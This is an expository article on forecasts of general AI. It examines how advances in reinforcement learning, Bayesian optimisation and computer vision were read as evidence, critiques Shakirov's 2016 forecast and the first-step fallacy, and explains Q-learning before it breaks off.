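# From advances in reinforcement learning, Bayesian optimisation and computer vision to forecasts of general AI: transfer learning and language understanding as the remaining gap

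## What narrow progress, general AI, transfer and language understanding mean

General artificial intelligence, or general AI, means a machine that can do, or quickly learn to do, most of the intellectual tasks that people do. During the 2010s computers caught up with people at several separate tasks. They sorted photographs by content, played Atari video games and the board game Go, and chose the settings of other computer programs, which engineers had done by trial and error. Some observers argued from this progress that general AI must be near.

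Other observers replied that a program that plays Go well cannot use that skill to play chess, let alone book a flight, so combining many such programs does not produce a general one. They also pointed out that the programs of the day did not understand language, through which people pass on most of what they know. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the term "first-step fallacy" for the assumption that an early success will lead to the final goal.

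Both sides appeared in print in the middle of the decade, often in mild or casual form. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) suggests that, given the recent advances in deep learning, one might expect researchers to predict human-level machines sooner than they had in 2012 and 2013. *What you wanted to know about AI*, a FastML blog post from about the time DeepMind published its Atari-playing program in *Nature*, makes the objection more bluntly. The blogger went through a program's captions for photographs. A few were good, but one was "a young boy has a baby in his mouth", and the blogger concluded that the technology did not understand numbers, colours or the meaning of words, and was nowhere near a real AI.

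In 2016 Luke Muehlhauser, who was studying AI forecasts for the grant-making Open Philanthropy Project, described the pattern behind such objections. The forecaster lists what current systems lack (hierarchical planning, say, or long-term memory) and guesses how long each item will take. Muehlhauser had not seen anyone base these guesses on much more than gut feeling. He admitted that he reasoned this way himself when he confidently predicted that machines would not reach human level within ten years.

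### Narrow systems, general capability and HLMI

A narrow system is built or trained for one task or a small family of tasks. A chess engine is narrow, and so is a program that marks tumours on scans. "Narrow" refers only to the range of tasks, so a narrow system may still be far better than any person at what it does.

Even for a single narrow task, the forecast date depends on how the task is defined. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and asked when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks. The combined answers gave AI an even chance of being able to replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper within 12 years, and of being able to research and write one within 19 years. Either task could be described as AI doing AI research, but the choice between them changes the forecast by seven years.

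General capability is the ability to do, or quickly learn, most of the intellectual tasks that people do. An office worker who has never handled an insurance claim still counts as able to, because she could learn in a few weeks. Muehlhauser tried to replace the vague words "most" and "quickly" with numbers. His machine would have to match the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. He showed that these thresholds depend on what someone is concerned about. Someone interested in the job market might prefer 70% of occupations, with a year's training, at human cost. Someone afraid of losing control of AI might pick only a few occupations, such as AI research and computer security, and ask when a machine could match the 90th-percentile worker after one month's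 training at any price. He added that a machine which had just reached the human level at the last occupation on any such list would probably be vastly better than people at many of the others, in which case there may never be a time when a machine is about as good as a person at everything.

More definitions have appeared since. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe eight in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND. One, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, divides human cognition into ten domains and gives each AI system a percentage score. OpenAI's GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%, with long-term memory among the serious gaps. Another definition, "transformative AI", requires a change in society as large as the Industrial Revolution but does not specify what the AI must be able to do.

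The choice of definition affects forecasts of when general AI will arrive. In early 2026 the forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, put it at about 2033, while the most recent large survey of researchers available to Sarma and colleagues gave 2047. A prediction site needs a question that someone can eventually settle, and Sarma and colleagues think this makes the target narrower and easier to reach, so the forecast date is earlier. This can explain only part of the fourteen-year gap, because the site's forecasters and the surveyed researchers are different groups and the survey was more than two years old by then.

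In October 2026 the outlet Cybernews polled 103 researchers, defining general AI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. The last condition requires transfer. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report on the poll, 22.3% said that such a system already exists, and 52.4% said that general AI needs a fundamental discovery. The sample is small, and the percentages are best read as a sign of how much specialists disagree even when given the same definition.

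High-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, is the strictest of the common terms. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, define it as the point "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They meant the term to capture what people mean by general AI as opposed to narrow AI. Their 352 respondents, surveyed in 2016, expected machines to reach 20 of 32 specific milestones within ten years, but gave HLMI only an even chance of arriving within 45 years. The people closest to the narrow advances therefore did not, as a group, see them as a sign that general AI was about to arrive.

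HLMI has had other meanings, which makes old forecasts easy to misread. In an earlier survey, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used it for a machine that could do the work of most professions at least as well as an ordinary person, and the median respondent gave that an even chance by 2040. In the 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the H stood for "human-level", and the term meant doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Grace and Salvatier's group pointed out that looser definitions should, other things being equal, produce earlier dates. Their own even-odds date, 2061, was 21 years later than Müller and Bostrom's, but the respondents were different people, so the definition cannot explain the whole gap.

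A cleaner comparison comes from the same survey. In 2016 Grace and colleagues put the HLMI question to most respondents and asked the others when all occupations would be fully automatable. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that beats people at every task ought to be able to take over every occupation. But the answers were 45 years for tasks and 122 years for occupations. In the 2023 round, the answers to the same two questions were 2047 and 2116.

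Grace and colleagues do not know why the occupations question drew later dates than the HLMI question. It came after questions about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and thinking through concrete cases may push dates back. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, although they were instructed to think about feasibility. That misreading is easy to make, and Sarma and colleagues also describe full automation as requiring economic deployment. Language models drafted their text, and the human authors revised it.

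The gap has persisted in every survey round so far. AI Impacts, a Berkeley group, published the newest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026 from answers it had collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, gives 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for all occupations. One in ten of the invited researchers replied, and AI Impacts thinks the survey underweights staff of the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues the sample was drawn from.

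The wording of the question affects forecasts even when the definition of HLMI stays the same. In 2023, half the respondents named the year in which HLMI would reach a given probability, and the other half gave its probability by a given year. Answers to the first question implied a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, and answers to the second implied a 50% chance within 34 years.

### Networks, training and test scores

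Most of the systems in this dispute are neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. For a photograph, the first layer receives the brightness values of the pixels, and the last layer might output scores for "cat", "dog" and "lorry".

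A neural network's weights start out random, so its output is useless at first. Training corrects the weights. In the simplest case, the training program compares the network's output with the right answer, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and shifts each weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over a large collection of examples, and nobody writes a rule for what a cat, for example, looks like. Deep learning is this method applied to networks with many layers.

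A large enough network can memorise its examples, so researchers keep some examples out of training and use them as a test set. The test photographs usually come from the same source as the training photographs, so a good score shows that the network works on new examples of the same kind, but not how well it works on other kinds. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use.

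A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare AI systems with one another and often with people. A headline announcing human-level image recognition usually means that a system has reached the score of some group of people on one benchmark. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them, and that test questions have leaked into training data. Their remedies include regularly replacing the questions and strictly controlling access to some of them. Scores can also depend on how a system is prompted. Language models became sharply better at adding large numbers when prompted to work step by step, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

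Three fields supply most of the evidence for the claim that general AI is near.

A reinforcement learning system receives observations of its surroundings and a reward, which is a number such as the score in a game. From these it learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions to collect as much reward as possible over time.

Bayesian optimisation starts from a record of settings already tried and how well each one worked. It then picks the next setting to try, using a statistical model of how untried settings are likely to perform.

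A computer vision system takes the pixels of an image or video and outputs a description that other software can use, such as a label for the whole image or a box around each object.

Bayesian optimisation is the least famous of the three. It belongs in the argument because a program that tunes other learning programs looks like a small version of a machine that improves itself, even though people don't usually associate tuning software with intelligence. Specialists also counted it among the field's advances. O'Reilly's *The frontiers of machine learning and AI* presents a 2018 keynote in which the researcher Zoubin Ghahramani discussed it alongside deep learning.

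### Transfer and language understanding

Transfer is the effect that learning one task has on how quickly or how well a learner picks up another. A good chess player who tries a new board game is already used to looking several moves ahead, and she knows that giving up a small piece to win a large one is usually a good idea. She will probably play decently after fewer games than someone who has never played a board game, and that difference is transfer (researchers have formal measures for it). Transfer can also be negative. If the aim of the new game is to lose all one's pieces, her chess instincts will hinder her for a while.

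DeepMind's Atari work shows why the objectors stressed this. The laboratory used one learning method for dozens of games but trained a new network for each, so nothing learned in one game carried over to the next. People who were impressed by the work tended to focus on the generality of the method, while others tended to focus on the narrowness of each system it produced.

The chess player can also learn something new without forgetting how to play chess, whereas a network that goes on to train on a new task may lose the old one. AI100, Stanford University's long-running study of the field, describes the challenge of continual learning as applying what a system learned in the past to new tasks, and learning those tasks without destroying what it already has.

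The claim that machines cannot transfer is therefore several claims, and the evidence differs for each. Developers now usually begin with pretraining, which means training a model on a large general dataset without a particular use in mind. They may follow it with fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset for one use. Transfer has occurred if the pretrained model needs fewer examples than a model trained from scratch. In-context learning is when a model does a new task from instructions or examples in the prompt (the text a user gives it), without any change to its weights. A critic may accept all of this and still deny that a machine can go on learning for months in a new job, as an employee does.

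Language understanding is harder to define. In the sentence "The van could not get under the bridge because it was too low," a reader knows at once that "it" is the bridge. Replacing "low" with "tall" makes "it" the van, although the grammar stays the same. The reader tells which is meant by applying knowledge of vans and bridges without noticing. In the sense that matters for the forecasts, understanding language means reliably working out the situation that a sentence describes, even when the sentence is new.

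For some philosophers, a system could correctly identify what every "it" refers to and still understand nothing, because understanding depends on what goes on inside the system. No test score can settle that objection. The FastML blogger's complaint was testable, because it was that the captions were wrong, and better captions would have answered it. A forecast of what machines will be able to do needs only the testable kind of understanding, which researchers built their language benchmarks to measure.

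### From 2012 to 2026

In 2012 a neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. DeepMind's Atari paper appeared in *Nature* in 2015, and its AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol a year later. From 2018 pretraining became the dominant approach in language processing, and in 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 made in-context learning widely known. ChatGPT followed in late 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023. From 2024 developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning to train language models that reason at length before they answer, which combined two older lines of research. Sarma and colleagues counted four laboratories that released major new models within 25 days at the end of 2025. In February 2026 OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself".

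## How an advance in one field is turned into a forecast of general AI

By the spring of 2016, neural networks made fewer errors than a person at classifying ImageNet photographs, and AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol. Neither result shows when general AI will arrive, so a forecaster has to assume something about how the tasks machines have mastered relate to the tasks they have not. People have done this in four ways: they extend a trend, count how many of the abilities on a list machines already have, expect a successful method to keep succeeding, or reason that because progress once came earlier than expected, it will do so again.

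Shakirov (2016), of the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, did all four in *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence with application to AI safety problem*. He wanted to show that superhuman AI was "reasonably possible even within next 5 to 10 years".

### Trends, lists, methods and surprises

The trend argument starts with measured progress in one field. In Shakirov's figures, the best error rate on ImageNet fell from 25.77% in 2011 to 3.57% in 2015, and he expected it to drop below 2% soon. This was a reasonable forecast for ImageNet, since the error had halved about every 17 months. At that pace it would have reached 0.3% around 2020. But roughly 0.3% of the human labels are wrong, so ImageNet could not have measured progress beyond that point. To forecast general AI from this trend, one must also assume that progress in classifying photographs tracks progress in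 other abilities, which nobody has plotted.

The choice of unit can hide that assumption. Shakirov converted neural networks' scores on questions about pictures into human ages. By his estimate, the best network performed at the level of a 4.45-year-old in May 2015 and a 6.2-year-old in March 2016. At that rate, the best network would have reached the level of an 18-year-old in late 2021. But a network that answers such questions about as well as a six-year-old can't do the other things a six-year-old does.

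What drives the curve also matters. According to *Modeling Progress in AI* (2015), a principled extrapolation needs a model that includes time or effort, and most work on benchmarks has neither, nor any theory of how one benchmark relates to another. If scores rose because more researchers used more computers, they will keep rising only while the numbers of researchers and computers grow. Shakirov did consider effort, calculating that a large country or company could buy 64,000 graphics processors and hire 2,000 researchers for a billion dollars. AI companies have since spent far more than that, so a lack of money can't excuse his forecast.

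Researchers can also plot progress only on abilities they can score. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) suggests that one reason AI's successes had all been narrow is that researchers could define a goal precisely enough to measure progress only in narrow settings. If so, the available trends cover a biased sample of abilities, and the missing ones may be missing because they are hard.

A component list divides general intelligence into parts so that forecasters can count how many already exist. In 2015 Mark Zuckerberg said that one of Facebook's goals for the next five to ten years was to do better than people at "vision, hearing, language, general cognition" (quoted by Mitchell, 2021, in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*). General cognition is only one of the four items, but it contains most of the problem. More recent lists include percentages. In *Some things to know about achieving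 artificial general intelligence*, Roitblat (2025) cites an estimate that machines already had 88% of the necessary capabilities, and doubts that anyone can justify such numbers. Even an accurate estimate would be a poor guide to when general AI will arrive if the missing 12% were much harder to achieve than the rest.

The parts must also work together, and progress on each part does not show how hard it will be to combine them. *Thoughts on short timelines* (2018), a blog post, argued that general AI was very unlikely within ten years. A commenter called Matthew pointed out that evolution had built the brain gradually. He inferred that there was no special ingredient, and that a system which coordinated enough specialised modules would be general. Another commenter, Brian, agreed with the conclusion but thought that building the coordinator might be the hardest part.

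The general-method argument is that a learning algorithm that mastered dozens of Atari games could master everything else too. Shakirov called AlphaGo "a powerful AGI in it's own very simple world". He thought it would become a real AGI if researchers extended it to continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel, and got it to work on hard real-world tasks. But getting it to work on those tasks is nearly all of what he was trying to predict.

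Roitblat explains why a method that works for games might not work on other problems. Chess and Go are well-structured problems because the possible positions, the moves and the test for winning are all known in advance. Many problems people face lack at least one of these. Someone trying to limit the damage from climate change first has to decide whether the task is to cut emissions, remove carbon from the air or build flood barriers. In Roitblat's view, people also structure the problem for current AI systems by choosing the task, the data, the network's design and the measure of success, so the machine only has to adjust its weights.

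He also gives an example of how a right answer can hide the method that produced it. The task is to use 31 dominoes to cover the 62 squares left on a chequerboard after two opposite corners are removed. A computer could try every arrangement and find that none works. A person might notice that the missing corners have the same colour, while every domino covers one square of each colour, so the task is impossible. Both answers are correct, but only the person's reasoning applies immediately to a board of any size.

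Surprise is the least explicit of the four. Shakirov observed that progress after 2011 had been faster than people expected, and thought another five years could make another very big difference. AlphaGo also arrived earlier than many specialists had forecast. A forecaster who was wrong about Go should distrust the beliefs behind the forecast, but she could conclude either that AI is more advanced than she thought or that Go was easier. People had misjudged the difficulty of chess. Roitblat recalls that Douglas Hofstadter, writing in 1979, expected winning at chess to require general intelligence, but programs later won by searching through a tree of possible moves.

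Mitchell thinks that people misjudge how hard tasks are to automate because they are unaware of most of what their own minds do. Walking down a crowded pavement feels easy but is hard to automate, and the reverse is true of some kinds of mathematics. Replying to a forum post that summarises her paper and shares its title, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, one reader took this as a reason to expect general AI sooner, because if chess and Go were easy all along, maths and physics might be easy too. Another reader objected that board games are finite, while maths and physics are open-ended. Language models have since become strong at mathematics, which supports the first reader's argument, at least for maths.

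### The same inference in numbers

Roitblat regards inferring a general method from a passed test as the fallacy of affirming the consequent: a general method would pass the test, the system passed the test, therefore the system has a general method. Rain makes the street wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it rained. It is still evidence of rain, though weaker evidence if someone often washes the street. Likewise, a passed test is evidence of a general method, but weaker evidence if systems without one often pass too. Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much a pass should raise the probability that the system has a general method.

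Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. The rule is then one multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

In this invented example, a forecaster gives HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within ten years. A network then beats the human score on a set of photographs. She thinks this had a 60% chance of happening by now if HLMI is within ten years, and a 30% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 2, which raises her forecast from 10% to about 18%. Machines then reach human scores in speech recognition and at a board game, and her new forecast depends on how she counts these results.

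| What she counts | Combined ratio | New odds | Probability of HLMI within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One advance | 2 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| Three advances, treated as independent | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 | 8 to 9 | 47% |
| Three advances with a shared cause | 2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 2.88 | 2.88 to 9 | 24% |
| Three advances and three failures, treated as independent | 1.49 | 1.49 to 9 | 14% |

Multiplying the three ratios of 2 together is correct only if, once the forecaster has assumed that HLMI is near or that it isn't, learning about one advance doesn't make the others more likely. This condition failed badly in the 2010s. Researchers had found that deep networks on fast chips could learn from large collections of examples, and they applied this method to one field after another. After the result on photographs, the forecaster should have expected success in speech whether or not HLMI was near. If she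 puts the chance of that success at 90% with HLMI near and 75% otherwise, the ratio for speech is only 1.2. With the same ratio for the board game, she ends with a 24% probability that HLMI is near, about half of what she would get by treating the three advances as independent.

Double counting of this kind is probably the most common error in these arguments, because each field has its own benchmark and the news reports each record separately. The shared cause appears only in the technical description of the systems, which most readers don't look at. Failures can be double counted too, since three failures with one cause don't amount to three separate reasons for doubt.

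A forecaster also needs to count the failures that go unmentioned. If an attempt had a 60% chance of success if HLMI is near and a 30% chance if it isn't, its chances of failure were 40% and 70%, so a failure has a likelihood ratio of 4/7. A forecaster who knows of three successes and three failures should end up at 14%, close to where she started. If she hears only about the successes and treats them as the whole record, she ends up at 47%. She would do better to ask how many attempts there were. With twenty attempts at the same chances, at least three successes are almost certain if HLMI is near and have a probability of about 96% if it isn't, so learning that there were at least three has a likelihood ratio barely above 1.

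*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), a report for RAND, describes a real case of this. In 1958 Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon announced that they had written a chess program. According to Dreyfus, it lost the few games on record, the last of them in 1960 to a ten-year-old novice, and its makers kept silent about the defeats. Meanwhile, the mathematician Norbert Wiener was telling philosophers that chess machines could answer a master's moves with the textbook replies up to some point in the middle game. Dreyfus was hostile to AI research, but his example shows how news of a success can spread without news of the failures that followed. The failures of the 2010s were easier to find. Mitchell, writing in 2021, recalls that several car makers had promised self-driving cars for 2020 and had still not delivered them.

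*Thoughts on short timelines* uses the same reasoning to reach a low final estimate, at most a 1–2% chance of general AI within ten years. Its author would have expected constant ground-breaking results if general AI were close, but in late 2018 saw none since AlphaGo's victory more than two years earlier. The post gives advanced transfer, such as playing many games well after training on one, as an example of such a result. The author admits that the lack of these results would be weak evidence if progress were going to speed up late, but thought this unlikely. By the same reasoning, the estimate should rise after a major advance, such as GPT-3 in 2020.

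The starting figure matters as much as the updates. Some people choose 10% because they don't know. One objection in the same post is that giving 10% each to nuclear war, financial collapse and enough other disasters would imply that something extraordinary is nearly certain to happen within the decade. A forecaster who started from 2% would reach less than 6% after updating on the three advances with a shared cause.

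### Shakirov's 70% of the brain

In his main argument, Shakirov assigned shares of the human cortex to different abilities and matched those abilities to published results. He concluded that neural networks worked at about human level for 70% of the cortex, but the results he cites support a weaker conclusion.

| Ability | Share of cortex | Support in Shakirov's own review |
|---|---|---|
| Low-level vision | 15% | Better than people at finding boundaries in images |
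| Recognising images and actions | 15% | Better than a person on ImageNet; no human score for video |
| Detecting and tracking objects | 15% | Rapid improvement, but no human score |
| Recognising and pronouncing speech | 15% | Worse than people on three of four test sets |
| Reinforcement learning | 10% | AlphaGo and the Atari programs |

On noisy recordings, for example, the best speech system got 21.79% of the words wrong, while people got 11.84% wrong. Shakirov wrote that speech recognition had not yet surpassed people but would probably do so in 2016, and then counted it as done. Without speech and object detection, his 70% falls to 40%, even if a program that plays Go counts as the whole of human reinforcement learning. Three of the five abilities are also forms of vision, and convolutional networks were behind the progress in all of them. Counting the brain areas separately therefore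 counts the same progress more than once, as counting headlines did in the invented example.

The test scores were a weak basis for forecasting general AI. A translation network scored 40.06 on BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches reference translations, while human translators scored 35.76 on the same texts. Yet later in the review, Shakirov looks forward to the time when machines "start to translate almost comparably to human professionals", so he evidently knew that the higher score didn't make the network a better translator.

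Even if the 70% figure had been correct, it would not have meant that 70% of the work toward general AI was done. The area of a brain region doesn't measure how hard its work is to reproduce, and regions have more than one job. The parietal lobe, which Shakirov gives to tracking objects, is also involved in attention and in handling numbers. He thought the rest would be no harder because the cortex has a similar structure all over, so its parts probably work on similar principles. It would be "somewhat strange", he wrote, if neural networks couldn't deal with the remainder within several years. But uniform tissue may still need very different training to do different things, since a child's cortex is as uniform as an adult's and the child still has much to learn.

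The remaining 30% was 10% for movement, which Shakirov thought inessential to intelligence, and 20% for complex reasoning, tool use and complex language. He based his timetable for these on progress in image recognition, where networks had gone from winning the ImageNet contest to beating the human score in less than three years. *A Neural Conversational Model*, a 2015 paper, described a chatbot that did better than the older program Cleverbot, and he expected human-level reasoning to follow just as quickly.

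That puts human-level reasoning before the middle of 2018, but it did not arrive by then. In September 2023, *Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel) still listed a limited capacity for complex multi-step reasoning among the weaknesses of models such as GPT-4. Models trained to reason at length came in 2024 and after. Even if they count as human-level, which many researchers would dispute, the forecast was about six years too early. Shakirov had taken the interval from a single case in one of the fastest-moving fields. ImageNet also had a fixed test and a human score to beat, whereas there was no agreed test for human-level reasoning.

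Shakirov based his forecast for conversation on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text. He argued that a network that writes something inconsistent must have given too much probability to an unsuitable word, so its perplexity can still fall, and that a chatbot with low enough perplexity would tell coherent stories and answer with common sense. The best model of Wikipedia text in his review had a perplexity of 27.1, meaning that it was on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 27 equally likely words. He predicted that larger versions would get below 20 and then below 15, and that a group of them trained on ten billion words would end well below 10. He considered it "quite probable" that chatbots would write reasonable stories and have common sense in 2016 itself.

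The perplexity forecast was fairly accurate, although it is hard to score because researchers soon moved to other networks and test texts. In 2019 Nvidia's Megatron-LM reached a perplexity of 10.8 on a different collection of Wikipedia articles. On the one-billion-word benchmark, where Shakirov reported 24.2, Google's Transformer-XL had reached only 21.8 by then.

The link from perplexity to common sense held up less well in the short run. From Claude Shannon's experiments on guessing the next letter, Shakirov calculated a human perplexity of at least about 11.8. He used only Shannon's lower estimate, and the upper one, converted in the same way, gives about 142. The models of 2016 may therefore already have been within the human range, but they could not hold a sensible conversation. One reason is that perplexity is an average over all the words in a text. Grammar and topic are enough to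 predict most of them, so a model can improve a great deal on those while still failing at the few that require reasoning.

Shakirov was right that next-word predictors would come to write stories and answer questions sensibly, as GPT-3 and its successors do. He deserves credit for this, because few people in 2016 expected it. But ChatGPT appeared six years after the date he gave, and low perplexity was not enough to produce it, because OpenAI also trained it on people's judgements of its answers.

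Shakirov's overall forecast period ends at the close of 2026. He forecast superhuman AI, and machines do not yet do every task better than people. About a fifth of the researchers in the October 2026 Cybernews poll thought that general AI already existed, but that is a weaker claim. Shakirov claimed only a reasonably high probability, so one miss doesn't refute him. Muehlhauser's forecast from the same year, that machines would not reach human level within ten years, has held up better.

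### The first-step fallacy

Complaints about this kind of reasoning are almost as old as AI research. In the 1950s, machine translation researchers quickly produced automatic dictionaries, and many felt that a working translator was close. Dreyfus quotes the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who explained the illusion by noting that researchers had solved many problems, but "just the simplest ones", and that the few that remained were very hard. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, an appendix to the report Dreyfus quotes, Bar-Hillel (1960) went further and argued that the goal itself was unattainable. By the mid-1960s, five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on the research.

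Dreyfus found the same pattern of early success and unexpected difficulty in game playing, problem solving and pattern recognition. He later adopted Bar-Hillel's term, the first-step fallacy. In a passage Mitchell quotes, he says people who commit it believe the field has been "inching along a continuum" towards AI from the start, so even a trivial improvement looks like progress to them. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this reasoning to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

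Comparing AI progress to climbing a tree to reach the moon assumes the point in dispute. We know that trees can't get us there because we know how high trees grow and how rockets work. Nobody has comparable knowledge about general intelligence. It is therefore a fallacy to treat a continuum from narrow advances to general AI as obvious, but this gives no reason to believe that the continuum doesn't exist.

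The history of machine translation shows that a new method can solve a problem much harder than the ones before it. The remaining problems were as hard as Bar-Hillel said, and decades passed before machines translated well. The systems that finally did so learned from examples and did not develop from the early dictionaries. In 2021, Mitchell included translating between hundreds of languages in a list of things that had proved relatively easy for machines.

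Mitchell observes that people hailed the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and GPT-3 as steps towards general AI. She follows Dreyfus in naming common sense as the recurring obstacle on the supposed continuum from narrow to general AI. In a talk summarised in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), she also argued that if narrow and general intelligence lay on one continuum, it would be difficult to explain why computers beat grandmasters at chess while young children beat computers at common-sense reasoning.

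This counts against the idea that machines must acquire abilities in the same order as people. It counts less against the idea that they become more general gradually, because they could do so in a different order, with grandmaster chess first and a child's common sense much later. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) quotes a related complaint from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, that people confuse real advances in "a particular aspect of AI" with the enormous job of building a mind with a will of its own. But he was discussing fears about AI, and a forecast of what machines can do doesn't require them to have a will.

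Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", made the disagreement explicit in 2014 with his "core AGI hypothesis" that building a system with broad scope and strong generalisation is a different kind of work from building a narrow one. He reports that most researchers in the older AGI community accept some form of it, while many who joined after the success of deep learning expect step-by-step improvement to be enough.

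### What would count as evidence

The best reply to Mitchell is that people can discover a continuum between narrow and general AI. Shakirov's tables listed separate specialised systems for translating, describing photographs, transcribing speech and holding a conversation. A single language model can now do most of this, and it can take on many new tasks from a few examples in the prompt. One reply to the forum post makes this point about GPT-3 and argues that, because learning from a few examples is so important, it is misguided to deny that the model was a step towards general intelligence. Mitchell's argument gives no reason to expect this growth in the number of tasks one system can do.

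*Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"* (2021) adds that even narrow advances carry over a little. Within a few years of AlphaGo, DeepMind produced MuZero, which applied similar methods to several board games and to Atari. The reviewer tentatively puts chess at 0.001% of general intelligence and GPT-3 at 1%, and concludes that GPT-3 is closer to the top than to chess in orders of magnitude. The percentages are guesses, and on a linear scale 1% is still close to zero. The reviewer also accepts that the first-step fallacy is real and thinks researchers should expect diminishing returns.

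Goertzel replies that the breadth is misleading. He describes language models as "closed-scope" systems, which can do a huge but fixed range of tasks because people have put examples of so many on the internet, and which generalise poorly beyond that range. He argues that people are different because they worked out how to do many of the things now on the internet, which nobody knew how to do a century ago. He had once written that no one had shown how to get complex language processing from a purely "emergentist" approach, a family that includes neural networks, and he concedes that language models have made that part of his claim untrue. His concession is evidence for the continuum, since one supposed difference in kind has turned out to be a matter of degree.

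The two views lead to different predictions. If generality comes by degrees, each new generation of models should get better at tasks its developers never trained it for and need fewer examples to learn an unfamiliar one. Scores on very different benchmarks should also tend to rise together. If general intelligence is different in kind, models should keep getting better at tasks that resemble their training data while some important ability, such as common sense or learning on the job, hardly improves.

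Another measure of generality is how much human work each new skill requires. According to Goertzel, people typically have to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system when its task changes slightly. If that work shrinks from one generation of systems to the next, the systems are becoming more general in the sense that matters for forecasts. The number of fields mastered mainly reflects the number of teams if each new field still needs its own team to collect data and design the training.

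Both sides would have to commit to predictions beforehand. Another reader of the forum post complained that sceptics such as Mitchell and Gary Marcus seldom attach numbers to their doubts, so it is hard to tell whether they expect general AI later than people who publish estimates do. The optimists have the opposite weakness, because they can count almost any new result as a step towards general AI. Anthony Oettinger, a pioneer of machine translation who wrote the preface to Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), thought that new evidence might some day confirm or destroy either position.

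The hardest part of testing Goertzel's view is finding tasks that are new to the model. When a model succeeds at something unusual, its training data may have included an example, in which case the success is consistent with both his view and the opposite one. A cleaner test would be to train a model only on text from before a certain date, then give it problems that people learned to solve later. Success on many of them would be strong evidence against a closed scope, because the training data could not have contained the solutions.

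## Reinforcement learning: what success in games and reasoning carries over to

Reinforcement learning produced the Atari programs and AlphaGo, which Shakirov took as signs that a general method already existed. The systems trained by a general method aren't necessarily general themselves, and researchers have since measured how much skill a system keeps when its task changes. The game-playing systems of the 2010s did badly on these tests. Language models trained in a similar way have done better, though the results conflict.

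### Learning from reward

A reinforcement learning system, or agent, repeatedly observes the state (its current situation) and uses its policy to choose an action. It then receives a reward and a new state, which the learning algorithm uses to update the policy. In the Atari game Breakout, the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. The state is the last few screens, the action is a movement of the paddle, and the reward is any change in the score.

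The main difficulty is delay. The player scores when the ball hits a brick, some time after the movement that sent it there, so the algorithm has to work out which movement earned the points. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) note in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that thousands of steps can separate an action from its reward.

Q-learning handles delay by estimating a number, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s. This is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. Later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ (gamma) of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is worth about 37% of an immediate one. After each step, the algorithm corrects its estimate:

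new Q(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new state, and "max" picks the highest estimate among the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α (alpha) scales each correction.

Suppose the agent's estimate for moving left is 5. Moving left scores 1 point, and the best action in the new state has an estimate of 8. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 8 = 8.92, so the old estimate was 3.92 too low. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate rises to 5.392. When the agent later updates the state before this one, it will use the higher estimate, so over many games the effect of a reward spreads back to the actions that led to it.

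A table of such estimates works for small problems, but Atari games have far too many possible screens. The deep Q-network, or DQN, replaces the table with a neural network that takes the screen as input and outputs an estimate for every action. Training adjusts the weights to shrink the squared difference between the network's estimate and the target.

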